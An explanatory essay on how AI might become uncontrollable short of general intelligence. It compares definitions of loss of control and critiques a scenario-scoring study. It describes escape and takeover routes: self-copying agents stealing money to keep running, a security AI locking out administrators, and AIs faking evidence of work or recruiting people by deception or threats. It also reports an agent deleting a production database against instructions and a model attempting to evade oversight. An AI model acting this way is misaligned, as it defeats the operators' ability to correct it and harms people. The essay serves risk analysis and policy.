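# How AI could become uncontrollable without general intelligence or superintelligence: maps of the routes to failure

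## What do AGI, superintelligence and uncontrollable AI mean?

An uncontrollable AI is one that can circumvent or counter nearly all the measures people take to correct its decisions or restrict its influence. Most discussion of uncontrollable AI concerns machines more intelligent than any human. Karl von Wendt, a science fiction novelist who also writes about AI risk, argued in 2022 that this focus was a mistake, because an AI might become uncontrollable while still falling well short of people in many respects. In 2023 a team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme for people entering the field, mapped the ways this could happen, and other researchers have made their own maps.

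### The basic vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, an AI at least as capable as a human in most intellectual domains. The same system could draft contracts and debug software about as well as the people who do those jobs. Superintelligence means an AI far more capable than any human in nearly every domain. Chess engines have played better than human champions for many years, but they are not superintelligent because they excel in only one domain.

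Most of the systems at issue today are built on a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models are examples. A language model becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools and let it pursue a goal over many steps.

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a November 2026 essay in the newsletter One Useful Thing, entrepreneurship professor Ethan Mollick describes telling Claude Fable 5.2, then Anthropic's newest model, to launch a business. It had to earn him at least $20,000 in a year while taking no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sales reps about park and water projects before they went out to bid. It read public agendas from 201 city and county governments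 to write the first issues, started to set up scheduled tasks, and asked whether it could begin sending records requests to local governments. Mollick told it to produce a demonstration and stop there. This ordinary human control depended on the agent asking permission and on Mollick being able to redirect it.

An AI is misaligned when it pursues objectives other than those its developers or users intend. One AI, trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, steered in an endless circle to collect bonus points instead of completing the course. The AI had not malfunctioned, but the score was a poor measure of what its designers wanted.

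An instrumental goal is a goal useful for reaching many other goals. For example, an agent whose task is to keep a website online would benefit from spare servers, money for hosting, and staying in operation, since it can't do its task if someone switches it off. An agent with almost any long-running task has similar reasons to gather resources and avoid interruption, which is why these goals so often bring an AI into conflict with people who want to correct it.

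To act on such reasons, the system must include itself in its model of the world. Von Wendt calls this strategic awareness, a term he takes from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. It doesn't imply consciousness or feeling. A chess engine lacks strategic awareness because it models the board but not the power cable that keeps it running. An agent has at least some if it plans a week's work and takes into account that its operator might end the run on Friday.

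An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Worldwide nuclear war is a familiar candidate, and von Wendt thinks an uncontrollable AI pursuing the wrong goal is another.

### How losing control became a story about superintelligence

The worry that people could lose control of machines is nearly as old as computing. In a script for a 1951 BBC broadcast, Alan Turing wondered where people would be left if a machine came to think more intelligently than they do. In 1960, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, imagined people using "a mechanical agency with whose operations we cannot efficiently interfere" once it has started, and concluded that they had better be sure of the purpose they put into it. A machine could fit Wiener's description by being too fast or too hard to stop, without being more intelligent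 than its makers.

The statistician Irving John Good gave the idea its lasting form in 1965, when he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same in turn. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intellect far behind. In Good's account, the problem of control arises when machines far surpass humans. He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

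Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, built on this in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Much of his argument depends on the claim that an AI's goals are independent of its intelligence, so a brilliant system could have a pointless aim. His best-known illustration is a superintelligent AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It keeps building factories until it has turned all accessible matter, including people, into paperclips, because human needs are not part of its goal.

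The extreme case understandably became the standard one, because if a machine is better than people at everything, nobody has to work out which of its abilities lets it escape correction. But this leads readers to think that the danger requires superiority at everything. Bostrom's argument, if it works, shows that a misaligned superintelligence would be enough for catastrophe. It does not settle whether something much less capable would also be enough.

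### Von Wendt's case for a different term

Von Wendt's proposal grew out of his frustration that claims which seemed obvious to people in AI safety met deep scepticism elsewhere. He blamed much of this scepticism on the terms "AGI" and "superintelligence", and had four complaints about them.

These terms are vague enough that two people can use the same word for quite different machines. Vagueness also makes a problem easier to ignore.

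They also take the human mind as the benchmark, which implies that an AI poses no existential risk until it is smarter than people. Estimates of when to worry then depend on opinions about the brain. Someone who believes that AGI needs consciousness, and that no machine can be conscious, will conclude that there is nothing to fear. In the surveys von Wendt cited in 2022, forecasts varied too widely to give much guidance. Average estimates put AGI around the middle of the century, with roughly a 25% chance within 15 to 20 years, but some researchers thought it plausible within ten years and others doubted it would ever come.

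His third complaint was that the words sound like science fiction, so listeners can dismiss them as unreal. This complaint is now the most dated, because by November 2026 people who run AI companies were arguing in public over whether superintelligence had already arrived.

The fourth is a conflict of interest. Laboratories such as OpenAI and DeepMind had committed to building AGI, so anyone who calls AGI an existential risk is attacking the stated purpose of powerful organisations and can expect them to fight any ban or slowdown. People with strong faith in markets or technology may react the same way. Andrew Ng, formerly head of development at the Chinese technology company Baidu, compared such fears to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

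Von Wendt meant the term "uncontrollable AI" to avoid these problems. Few developers would dispute that an uncontrollable AI is bad, and he thought the term rightly put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to build such a system to show that it would be beneficial. He did not know which abilities an AI would need to become uncontrollable and suggested this as a subject for research. His wording also varied, from an AI that can counter "most" human measures to one that can counter "nearly all" of them, which is a considerable difference. The new term is therefore somewhat vague too, but at least the vagueness is about the relation between an AI and the people trying to correct it, which is where the danger is supposed to lie.

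### What systems could do in late 2026

Researchers commonly describe the abilities of current systems as jagged, meaning very strong on some tasks and weak on others that look easier. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) describes systems that achieved gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but had trouble counting the objects in an image. It also says that agents could reliably complete programming tasks that would take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier.

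Nine months later Anthropic was advertising much longer work. According to the company, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, an engineer asked Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents (agents to which it handed parts of the job) around the clock for eight days, and the result boots on a laptop. The comparison with February is loose, because agents managed half an hour reliably, whereas the operating system is a single success that Anthropic chose to publicise.

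The models' weaknesses have changed too. Mollick found few plain errors in Fable 5.2's work but many failures of judgment. He thought its research paper on company registration fees was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students, but it ran to 182 pages because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. The commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, made a harsher complaint about OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, also from November, that it solves extremely hard problems and then struggles to tell what the user wanted. These are two users' impressions, but they agree on the weakness, and a very capable system that misjudges what people want from it gives little reassurance about control.

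### Has AGI arrived?

On 3 September 2026, at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman told journalists, "Welcome to the AGI era." Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, read this as a claim about history that people can confirm only in retrospect, not as a report that Astra had passed a test for AGI. According to *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an essay on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, and Brockman replied that AGI was now more of a mission-level or spiritual concept.

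The best evidence for the claim came from ARC-AGI-3, a test from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the rules and the aim, and then win. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The lower score came from the Standard harness, which is used for every company's models and let Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. With the Provider Adapter, which produced the higher score, Astra also kept its internal reasoning state from one request to the next and could compress long conversations. In the adapter runs at its highest reasoning setting, it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

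Many reports compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but those scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points this out and acknowledges that TNW's own coverage had made the same mistake. The fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large jump in one generation.

ARC Prize nonetheless declined to call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its games are closed worlds with fixed rules, so doing well in them is progress towards that ability but falls far short of demonstrating it. Results from newer models have not settled the question. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports December results in which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% with the Standard harness. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score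 with the Standard harness, at 81.2%.

The answer differs under other definitions. OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, but the news site EconoTimes noted in October 2026 that the company had published no Astra result on GDPval, OpenAI's test of such work. Mollick used a narrower standard, an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer, and judged that Fable 5.2 was "almost" there.

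The same dispute then arose over superintelligence. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Two days later Elon Musk said that superintelligence had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) noted that he named no model and offered no evidence. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, a skill most 17-year-olds learn in about 20 hours of practice. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) added that neither AGI nor superintelligence has an agreed threshold.

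### Why a disputed threshold makes a poor alarm

A government that decided in 2022 to take loss of control seriously once AGI arrived would have faced conflicting claims in September 2026. Brockman had welcomed AGI, ARC Prize had refused to recognise it, and no test could have settled the disagreement because they were using different definitions. Huxiu counts four incompatible definitions in circulation, based on economic value (OpenAI), efficiency of learning (François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests), a profile of cognitive abilities (DeepMind) and the acceleration of research (Anthropic). Companies with a lot of money at stake have also moved away from the concept. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft once had terms that the arrival of AGI would trigger, but Huxiu reports that they have been replaced by a fixed period, whose end anyone can identify.

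The standard for AGI also keeps changing. ARC Prize designs its tests to find what people can do and AI still cannot, so each success leads to a harder test. Faisal reports that the next one, on inventing new ideas, is due in early 2027. This approach is a sensible way to study intelligence, but a regulator who waited for AI to pass the last such test would have to wait until designers could no longer think of a harder one.

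Agreeing on a definition of AGI would not help much if the definition measured the wrong thing. When OpenAI launched Astra, it said the model still sometimes attempts to evade human oversight, a remark that TNW's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* described as buried beneath the benchmark claims. OpenAI also called Astra its most aligned model on the launch page. People who care about control need to know how often such attempts occur and whether they succeed, and neither depends on whether Astra counts as AGI. LeCun's objection that AI drives badly is a fair point against the word "superintelligence", but a system running in a data centre may not need to drive in order to deceive its operators.

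Progress towards AGI is at least a rough proxy for danger, since broad ability presumably makes it easier for an AI to resist correction, and outsiders can track that progress with public tests. Uncontrollability is much harder to test for. A system that plainly met von Wendt's definition would already have got past the people watching for it, so detecting it then would be too late. Von Wendt proposed finding out which abilities and circumstances make an AI uncontrollable, and drawing red lines some way short of them.

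## When has control over an AI been lost?

In 2025 a coding agent deleted an entire production database, the live data a business runs on, despite explicit instructions not to make any changes. Taken literally, the definition of loss of control in the European Union's guidance for AI companies covers this accident, but the definition in the International AI Safety Report does not. Von Wendt wanted to draw red lines some distance before the point where control is lost, which is hard to do without agreement on where that point is.

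The deletion is one of the examples in the *Loss of Control Playbook* by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), a study from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. They found no agreed definition of "loss of control" in the literature on AI, and other industries use the term for different things. In aviation it can mean that an aircraft has left its intended flight path, in the nuclear industry that someone has lost a radioactive source, and in cybersecurity that outsiders have gained access to personal data.

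### Six definitions

Von Wendt defines uncontrollability as the ability to defeat nearly all human correction. An AI could have this ability for months before anyone tried to correct it and found out. Most later definitions instead describe a situation that people end up in.

The EU's definition is in the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. As Stix and colleagues quote it, the Code covers risks from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The word "reliably" makes the definition very broad, because current systems often fail to follow instructions.

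The first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, has a narrower definition, under which AI systems must "come to operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". The report and the Code differ even though Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the report, also chaired one of the working groups for the Code's safety chapter. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues replaced "no clear path" with the condition that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible".

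In a report on emergency preparedness, the American research organisation RAND defines loss of control as situations in which "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* defines it as an AI diverging so far from its authorised constraints that the operator is "no longer able to prevent, constrain, or revert undesired and unintended outcomes". Elsewhere, the paper treats the last of these abilities, to revert, as returning the system to a previous safe state, which is different from undoing what the system did.

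| Definition | What kind of AI | If people can regain control | What people have lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Wendt, 2022 | One able to defeat nearly all countermeasures | Does not count | The power to correct or restrict it |
| European Commission, 2025 | Any general-purpose model | Can still count | Reliable direction, modification or shutdown |
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 | General-purpose | Counts only if there was no clear path | Anyone's control |
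| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | General-purpose, with advanced abilities to undermine control | Counts only if the cost is extreme | Anyone's control |
| RAND, 2025 | Autonomous and general-purpose | Not specified | Oversight that adequately constrains the AI |
| Institute for Security and Technology | Any AI system | Does not count if the operator can undo the outcome | The operator's power to prevent, constrain or revert |

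### How capable does the AI have to be?

Some authors reviewed by Stix and colleagues suggest that loss of control becomes possible once AI is more intelligent than people, and others write explicitly about superintelligence. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". If loss of control is defined as something only a superintelligence can cause, no experiment or accident could show that a less intelligent system had caused it. Russell's phrase is nearly circular, because "sufficiently capable" means capable enough to escape control, but it leaves researchers to discover which abilities are needed.

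"General-purpose" is a much weaker condition than general intelligence. Bengio and colleagues use it for systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, including ordinary chatbots. The condition excludes narrow systems, such as the software that drives a car, but does not require an AI to match people at any particular task.

At least one definition of loss of control has moved away from AGI. The first version of the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities agreed in 2025 by AI researchers from companies, universities and governments, defined loss of control in terms of "advanced AI systems such as AGI". The July 2026 version (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) kept most of the sentence but left out "such as AGI".

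### Getting control back

The 2025 wording of the International AI Safety Report left it unclear whether a disaster counts as a loss of control if people recover from it slowly and at great expense. Stix and colleagues illustrate the problem with a scenario by Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux. Companies and public services adopt an AI that protects them from cyberattacks. It comes to treat human delay as a security risk, locks administrators out, and treats attempts to shut it down as threats. Work at hospitals and ports slows drastically. The AI has embedded itself in firmware and backups and resists removal, but people eventually take the systems offline. While this is happening, nobody has a clear path to regaining control, even though a path exists.

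The 2026 wording settles this question, because such a recovery would be extremely costly. (Charlotte Stix, the Playbook's lead author, contributed to the 2026 edition.) But people in the middle of an incident may not know how costly recovery will be. Officials who waited to be sure that control was irrecoverable would act too late, so such a definition is better for describing the danger than for deciding when to respond.

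The EU's wording has the opposite drawback. It catches problems early but also includes many minor ones. Stix and colleagues worry that alarms over minor failures would make people more sceptical of the serious threat. They also point out that control may be lost gradually, with the damage appearing only later, so that nobody can say when the loss happened. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks gradual loss is more likely than sudden loss.

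### Control, oversight and whose control counts

Oversight means that people can see and judge what an AI is doing, while control means that they can change what it does. The two usually go together, but engineers could watch an AI spread through a network without being able to stop it. They could also have a working off switch and not know that they should use it.

The second situation is already a concern. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues observe that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI inside their companies, including for safety evaluations, and that human operators may struggle to verify the results. Such a company could still turn its models off, and if they also follow instructions and accept changes, it has kept control under the EU's definition. But it may be losing the oversight it needs to know when to intervene, which would count as a loss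 of control under RAND's definition if there were also harmful consequences.

Whether control has been lost also depends on whose control counts. Suppose thieves copy a model and run it on their own computers. The company that built it can't shut down that copy, but the thieves can, so the model is not outside "anyone's control". A company can also give up control legally by publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then download and modify the model, and the company cannot take it back. If "humans" in the EU definition meant only the developer, every such release would immediately be a loss of control. A more sensible reading is that "humans" means whoever is responsible for running the system.

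### From 130 works to 12 scenarios

Stix and colleagues found no agreed definition of loss of control, so they tried to work out what researchers have in mind when they describe it in detail. They reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies, and kept passages that explained how an AI brings about some outcome, through either a story or a detailed argument.

Most of these works never use the phrase "loss of control", so the team accepted a scenario if it fitted any one of four definitions, which left 40 scenarios. The definitions came from the EU Code, the 2025 International AI Safety Report, the 2025 Singapore Consensus and a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. This can't have been a demanding test, because the bill's definition is so broad that it includes an AI that merely behaves contrary to its instructions.

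The team then asked whether each outcome was specific enough to put a price on, and only 12 were. They found existing estimates of the same or very similar events for six of these and made rough calculations for the rest. In one scenario, AI systems cause long blackouts while trying to balance the electricity grid. The team assumed that 5% to 15% of demand in the EU and the United States would go unmet for three months, at a loss of $10,000 to $15,000 per megawatt-hour, and calculated an average loss of $2.26 trillion.

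To separate serious events from minor ones, Stix and colleagues borrowed a threshold from the US Department of Homeland Security. A 2011 assessment led by the department set the threshold for a national-level event at $100 million in direct losses for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, and at $1 billion for cyberattacks on data. They took the higher figure and adjusted it for inflation to about $1.4 billion.

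The paper distinguishes three degrees and describes the boundaries between them as inexact. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain, and it falls below the threshold for loss of control. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult to contain, but people can eventually contain it. Strict loss of control is as severe and permanent as an event can be, and the main example is human extinction.

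### How the scale works

The Playbook's chart plots severity against persistence, each on a scale from 0 to 100. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes stopping the AI from doing more damage and halting the process it has already set off. The Playbook compares this to stopping a row of dominoes partway through its fall, without standing the fallen ones back up.

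They convert an estimated cost into a score with a logarithmic formula:

score = 100 × log10(dollars) / log10(5.5 × 10^14)

A loss of $1 scores 0, because the logarithm of 1 is 0, and a loss of $550 trillion scores 100. Each tenfold increase in loss adds roughly 6.8 points. The threshold of $1.4 billion scores about 62, because log10(1.4 × 10^9) / log10(5.5 × 10^14) is about 9.146 / 14.740, or 0.620.

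Applying the formula to the costs in the Playbook's appendix gives these scores:

| Scenario | Estimated cost | Score |
|---|---|---|
| An AI copies itself onto other computers and steals from financial systems | $3 billion | 64 |
| An email assistant leaves a population anxious and distrustful | $6.3 billion a year | 66 |
| AI systems managing the electricity grid cause long blackouts | $2.26 trillion | 84 |
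| An AI misreads Chinese manoeuvres and sets off a regional conflict | $5.5 trillion | 86 |
| A security AI locks administrators out of critical systems | $13.3 trillion | 89 |
| An AI helps terrorist groups release biological weapons | $14.4 trillion | 89 |
| People struggle to stop an automated production network | $16.7 trillion | 90 |
| An AI releases a virus that kills 25% to 35% of humanity | $120 trillion | 96 |
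| Human extinction (four scenarios) | $543.5 trillion | 100 |

Eight of the 12 scenarios are bounded, four are strict and none is a deviation. Stix and colleagues conclude that researchers generally use "loss of control" for events above the threshold, and therefore not for anything AI has done so far. (A note in the Playbook puts the cheapest plotted scenario at $30 billion, whereas the appendix has one at $3 billion, but both are above the threshold.)

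That conclusion rests on a small and uneven sample of 12 scenarios, half of which come from two publications. People who write scenarios about AI also tend to choose disasters, since a minor loss, such as a lost database, hardly warrants a scenario. The pricing requirement favours outcomes whose cost is easy to calculate, and the authors acknowledge that extinction may be overrepresented for this reason. To price extinction, they averaged an estimate of $600 trillion, which values a human life at $50,000, and the total wealth of the world, about $487 trillion.

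The bounded category is also very broad, since it includes both the theft and the virus, which costs 40,000 times as much. The authors expect later research to divide the category further, and a government would need those divisions to decide what to prepare for. The logarithmic scale also gives the worst outcomes similar scores, so the deaths of at least two billion people score less than five points below extinction.

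### One cost for both axes

A more serious weakness is that the team did not measure severity and persistence separately. They found persistence too hard to estimate because few scenarios include much information about it, so they used the same economic estimate for both. Every scenario therefore has the same score on both axes, so all 12 lie on a diagonal line and the chart only ranks them by cost.

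Stix and colleagues defend substituting cost for duration with evidence that longer blackouts, heatwaves and recessions cost more than short ones. They are right about this, and cost is probably a fair guide to duration for many disasters, but a short event can cost more than a long one. Two of their estimates also leave out most of the duration they are supposed to measure. The production network causes "decades of economic dislocation", but they base its cost on the fall in world output over the first three years of the Great Depression, and call the resulting figure extremely conservative. For the email assistant, they count a single year of extra medical costs, although people in the scenario take years to notice the problem.

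The team also excluded human disempowerment, in which people gradually lose their say over the future, because its effects are so uncertain. But one of the four extinction scenarios began as an argument about permanent disempowerment. It qualified because its author, Leonard Dung, thinks extinction is the most likely form that disempowerment would take. Economic cost would also be a strange measure of disempowerment, because the measured loss might be zero if people were prosperous but permanently unable to change how AI systems run their society.

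### The deleted database

The coding agent ignored an explicit instruction, so its user could not reliably direct it. Read literally, the EU definition covers the accident. It also covers a purchase by OpenAI's agent Operator, whose user had only asked it to find the cheapest option. OpenAI had trained Operator to ask for consent before buying anything.

Stix and colleagues doubt that the Code's drafters meant to include such cases. They argue partly from their literature review, in which no scenario fell below the threshold, but the sample is too small to support much. Their better argument is that the Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, meaning one with a "significant impact on the Union market" that can spread at scale, and a single deleted database has no such impact. Even so, a regulator might reasonably want companies to study such accidents, and they accept that some deviations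 could be early signs of something worse.

The other definitions mostly exclude the deletion. It does not meet von Wendt's definition because the agent did not defeat any attempt to stop it, and it does not meet either version of the International AI Safety Report's definition because regaining control was simple. Under the Institute for Security and Technology's operator-based definition, the answer could depend on whether the company can revert the outcome from a backup, even though the backup has nothing to do with the AI. Without one, the data are gone for good, although the agent stopped long ago and does whatever its operator says.

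The Playbook classes the accident as a deviation because it cost far less than $1.4 billion. If the same agent made the same mistake at a large bank and caused $2 billion in losses before an engineer stopped it with one command, the event would score 63. That is just inside bounded loss of control, a category meant for events that are difficult to contain. The higher score would reflect only the value of the data, since the agent would be no harder to stop.

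### A program nobody can remove

The next case is an AI program that copies itself between computers faster than people can delete it. It uses a little computing power and steals small sums to pay for more, but does no other harm. The program clearly meets the EU definition, because nobody can shut it down. It also meets both versions of the International AI Safety Report's definition if it is a general-purpose AI. That condition matters because ordinary computer worms can also linger for years without any intelligence.

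Von Wendt's definition is less decisive. The program survives every attempt to remove it, but people might still restrict its influence by blocking its payments and protecting important systems. If those measures worked, the program would be impossible to remove but not quite uncontrollable. RAND's definition probably excludes it while its effects stay small, unless the possibility of catastrophe is enough.

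The Playbook handles this case worst. Its closest scenario, the AI that copies itself and steals from financial systems, scores 64 because the team counted the stolen money. If the AI had stolen $300 million instead of $3 billion, the scenario would have scored 57.5 and been classed as a deviation. The Playbook describes deviations as relatively easy to contain, but a program whose copies keep coming back is not. With a separate axis for persistence, this case would have scored near the top on that axis and near the bottom on the other.

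Such a program remains hypothetical, but it is less remote than it was. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that models could not reliably complete key steps of copying themselves, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. By July, the Singapore Consensus described agents that earned money through cryptocurrency transfers to keep themselves running. It also reported "credible fears" among scientists that some AI systems might soon become like an invasive species in cyberspace. People may release such agents deliberately, in which case the AI would not have to escape.

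### An institution that cannot work without its AI

Finally, take a benefits agency that has used an AI to assess claims for ten years. The experienced staff have left, the old procedures no longer exist, and nobody can explain most of the decisions. The AI follows its instructions and has never resisted a correction. The agency's managers could switch it off this afternoon, but then millions of people would not receive their benefits.

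By von Wendt's definition, this AI is not uncontrollable, because it does not counter human attempts to control it. The operator-based definition also excludes it, since the system has not diverged from its authorised constraints. That exclusion is in tension with the Institute for Security and Technology's own expectation that loss of control will emerge gradually, as models exert influence across social, economic and decision-making domains. Much of that influence could be fully authorised, so the definition would not count it as loss of control.

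The EU definition depends on what counts as being able to shut something down. The managers have the physical means, but this hardly counts as an ability if the consequences would always be too severe for them to use it. RAND's word "oversight" describes the agency's problem better, because its staff can no longer judge the decisions they are supposed to supervise. If the AI began to reject valid claims, they might not notice for a long time.

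The cost condition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report seems to fit the agency well, since taking back the work would be extremely expensive. But Bengio and colleagues limit their discussion to active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight. They call problems like the agency's passive loss of control and cover some of them under risks to human autonomy. The Singapore Consensus, published five months later, includes "passively ceding control" in its definition, along with gradual changes that give AI systems more economic, cultural and governmental influence. Other researchers define control as people's ability to set and achieve goals. By that definition, the agency could lose control while the off switch still works.

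## Can an AI escape control without general intelligence?

Von Wendt argued that an AI could escape control without general intelligence by comparing the conflict to a game. An AI plans its actions to bring about some state of the world, and people who object to the likely outcome try to correct its decisions or turn it off. If the AI succeeds anyway, it has won what he called a "game of dominance". Machines had already beaten the best human players at chess and Go without anything like general intelligence. Von Wendt admitted that the game of dominance is far more complex, but he thought an AI could win it while lacking many human abilities.

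His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People lose control of an AI if it wins the conflict over its correction.
2. To win, the AI needs only enough skill to beat the opposition it actually meets.
3. The skills this takes are a subset of human intellectual abilities.
4. Speed, copying and access can make up for weaknesses in those skills.
5. So an AI could become uncontrollable without being generally intelligent.

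### How the argument works

The opposition is whoever is in a position to stop the AI. A lone engineer on call over a holiday weekend is weaker opposition than the same company's whole security team on Monday, and both are weaker than a national cyber agency. The same AI could therefore be controllable in one place and uncontrollable in another, and testing the AI alone would not reveal the difference.

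The AI von Wendt describes needs a model of the world good enough to compare the current state of the world with its goal. It has to choose actions that close the gap, carry them out by operating machines or influencing people, check the results and revise the plan. It also needs enough strategic awareness to recognise an attempt to switch it off as an obstacle. He thought manipulating people would be especially useful, and that moving through space, handling tools and understanding physical processes might matter much less.

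Computers have some advantages that make up for mediocre skill. They decide faster than people, remember more and can draw on far more data, and anyone with the hardware can run many copies of a program. Access may matter most, because an agent with an administrator's password doesn't need to be good at hacking. Mollick's business agent asked before it contacted local governments, but he could have given it permission to do so at the start.

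The premises don't fully support the conclusion, though. Suppose an agent makes a forbidden bank transfer in the two seconds before anyone can press stop. It has achieved its goal and so won that conflict, but its operator shuts it down a minute later and it never runs again. Von Wendt's own definition of an uncontrollable AI requires it to defeat nearly all human measures, so it must win nearly every such conflict, including the ones that follow when people know what they are dealing with. To keep winning, the AI must use its early win to make later ones easier, for example by spending the money on servers nobody knows about. Von Wendt expected an AI that could improve itself in this way to reach superintelligence eventually, but only after people had lost control of it.

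### Sotala's crucial capabilities

Kaj Sotala, a researcher on long-term AI risk, had made much the same point four years earlier in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018). Critics rightly point out that the usual story, in which one research group builds an AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world, depends on every one of its details coming true. Sotala responded by looking for "disjunctive" scenarios, meaning different ways to reach a disaster, any one of which would be enough.

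One of these concerns ability. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, his summary of the work, Sotala observes that superintelligence worries people because it is assumed to include whatever abilities a world takeover requires. An AI with only those abilities would be just as worrying, even if it were "dumb" in other respects. He calls these abilities crucial capabilities. He has no complete list of them and concentrates on three that could do great damage: social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare.

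Sotala's argument holds even if an AI outdoes people only on the dimensions of intelligence that matter for a takeover. This also answers a common criticism of the subject, that intelligence has many dimensions and so nothing can simply be "more intelligent" than people.

How skilled an AI must be in a crucial capability depends on its surroundings. For example, it would need more skill in biological warfare to pose a major risk in a world with good vaccines and early detection. A position of power can also replace skill almost entirely. Sotala notes that someone of ordinary human intelligence could start a world war if they had authority over a nuclear power's arsenal.

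Sotala also set a lower threshold for what the AI has to achieve. Bostrom had defined a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". That definition seems too narrow, because it excludes an AI that destroys humanity but perishes in the attempt. Sotala therefore added the major strategic advantage, which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. A catastrophe is defined as serious damage worldwide that kills at least ten million people.

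An AI with a major advantage may never have to break out. Sotala lists several reasons its makers might release it voluntarily, including competition, crime, a belief that the AI deserves freedom, confidence that it is safe, and desperation, as when someone near death has little to lose. He also describes an AI that officially only advises a company. Because its advice has never been wrong, no manager will risk their job by going against it, so the AI runs the company while still formally confined.

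Sotala's work supports von Wendt's premise about a subset of skills, with two qualifications. First, most of it concerns AI with general intelligence, although he says crucial capabilities could emerge anywhere between "narrow AI" and superintelligence. Second, a major strategic advantage is defined by harm, which is different from loss of control. An AI that designs a pathogen at a terrorist's request may help kill ten million people without ever resisting correction.

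### Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, based his argument on the number of copies of an AI that could be run. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, he supposed that an AI able to do more or less the same intellectual tasks as a person would arrive around 2036. It would have no body but could do anything a person can do remotely from a computer. Drawing on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he also assumed that training such a system takes vastly more computing power than running it. Whoever trained it would then have enough computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

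Illustrative round numbers show how the estimate gets so large. Suppose training takes 10^30 arithmetic operations and running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so one copy uses about 3.15 × 10^21 operations a year. The 10^30 operations used for training could therefore run about 317 million copies for a year.

Karnofsky notes that his figure is more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, more than 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and about 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. He thinks the number would grow, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the hardware they had. In 80,000 Hours' interview with him, *How AI could take over the world*, the possible number of copies rises to tens or hundreds of billions.

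Karnofsky accepts that people's ability to switch off servers makes things harder for the AIs, but he isn't very reassured by it. The AIs might use payment, deception or threats to recruit people to rent property and servers for them. They might also stay on a company's own servers and fake evidence that they were doing their assigned work. Once they had a safe headquarters, they could become strong enough that governments would hesitate to attack it, as governments hesitate to attack many small countries today.

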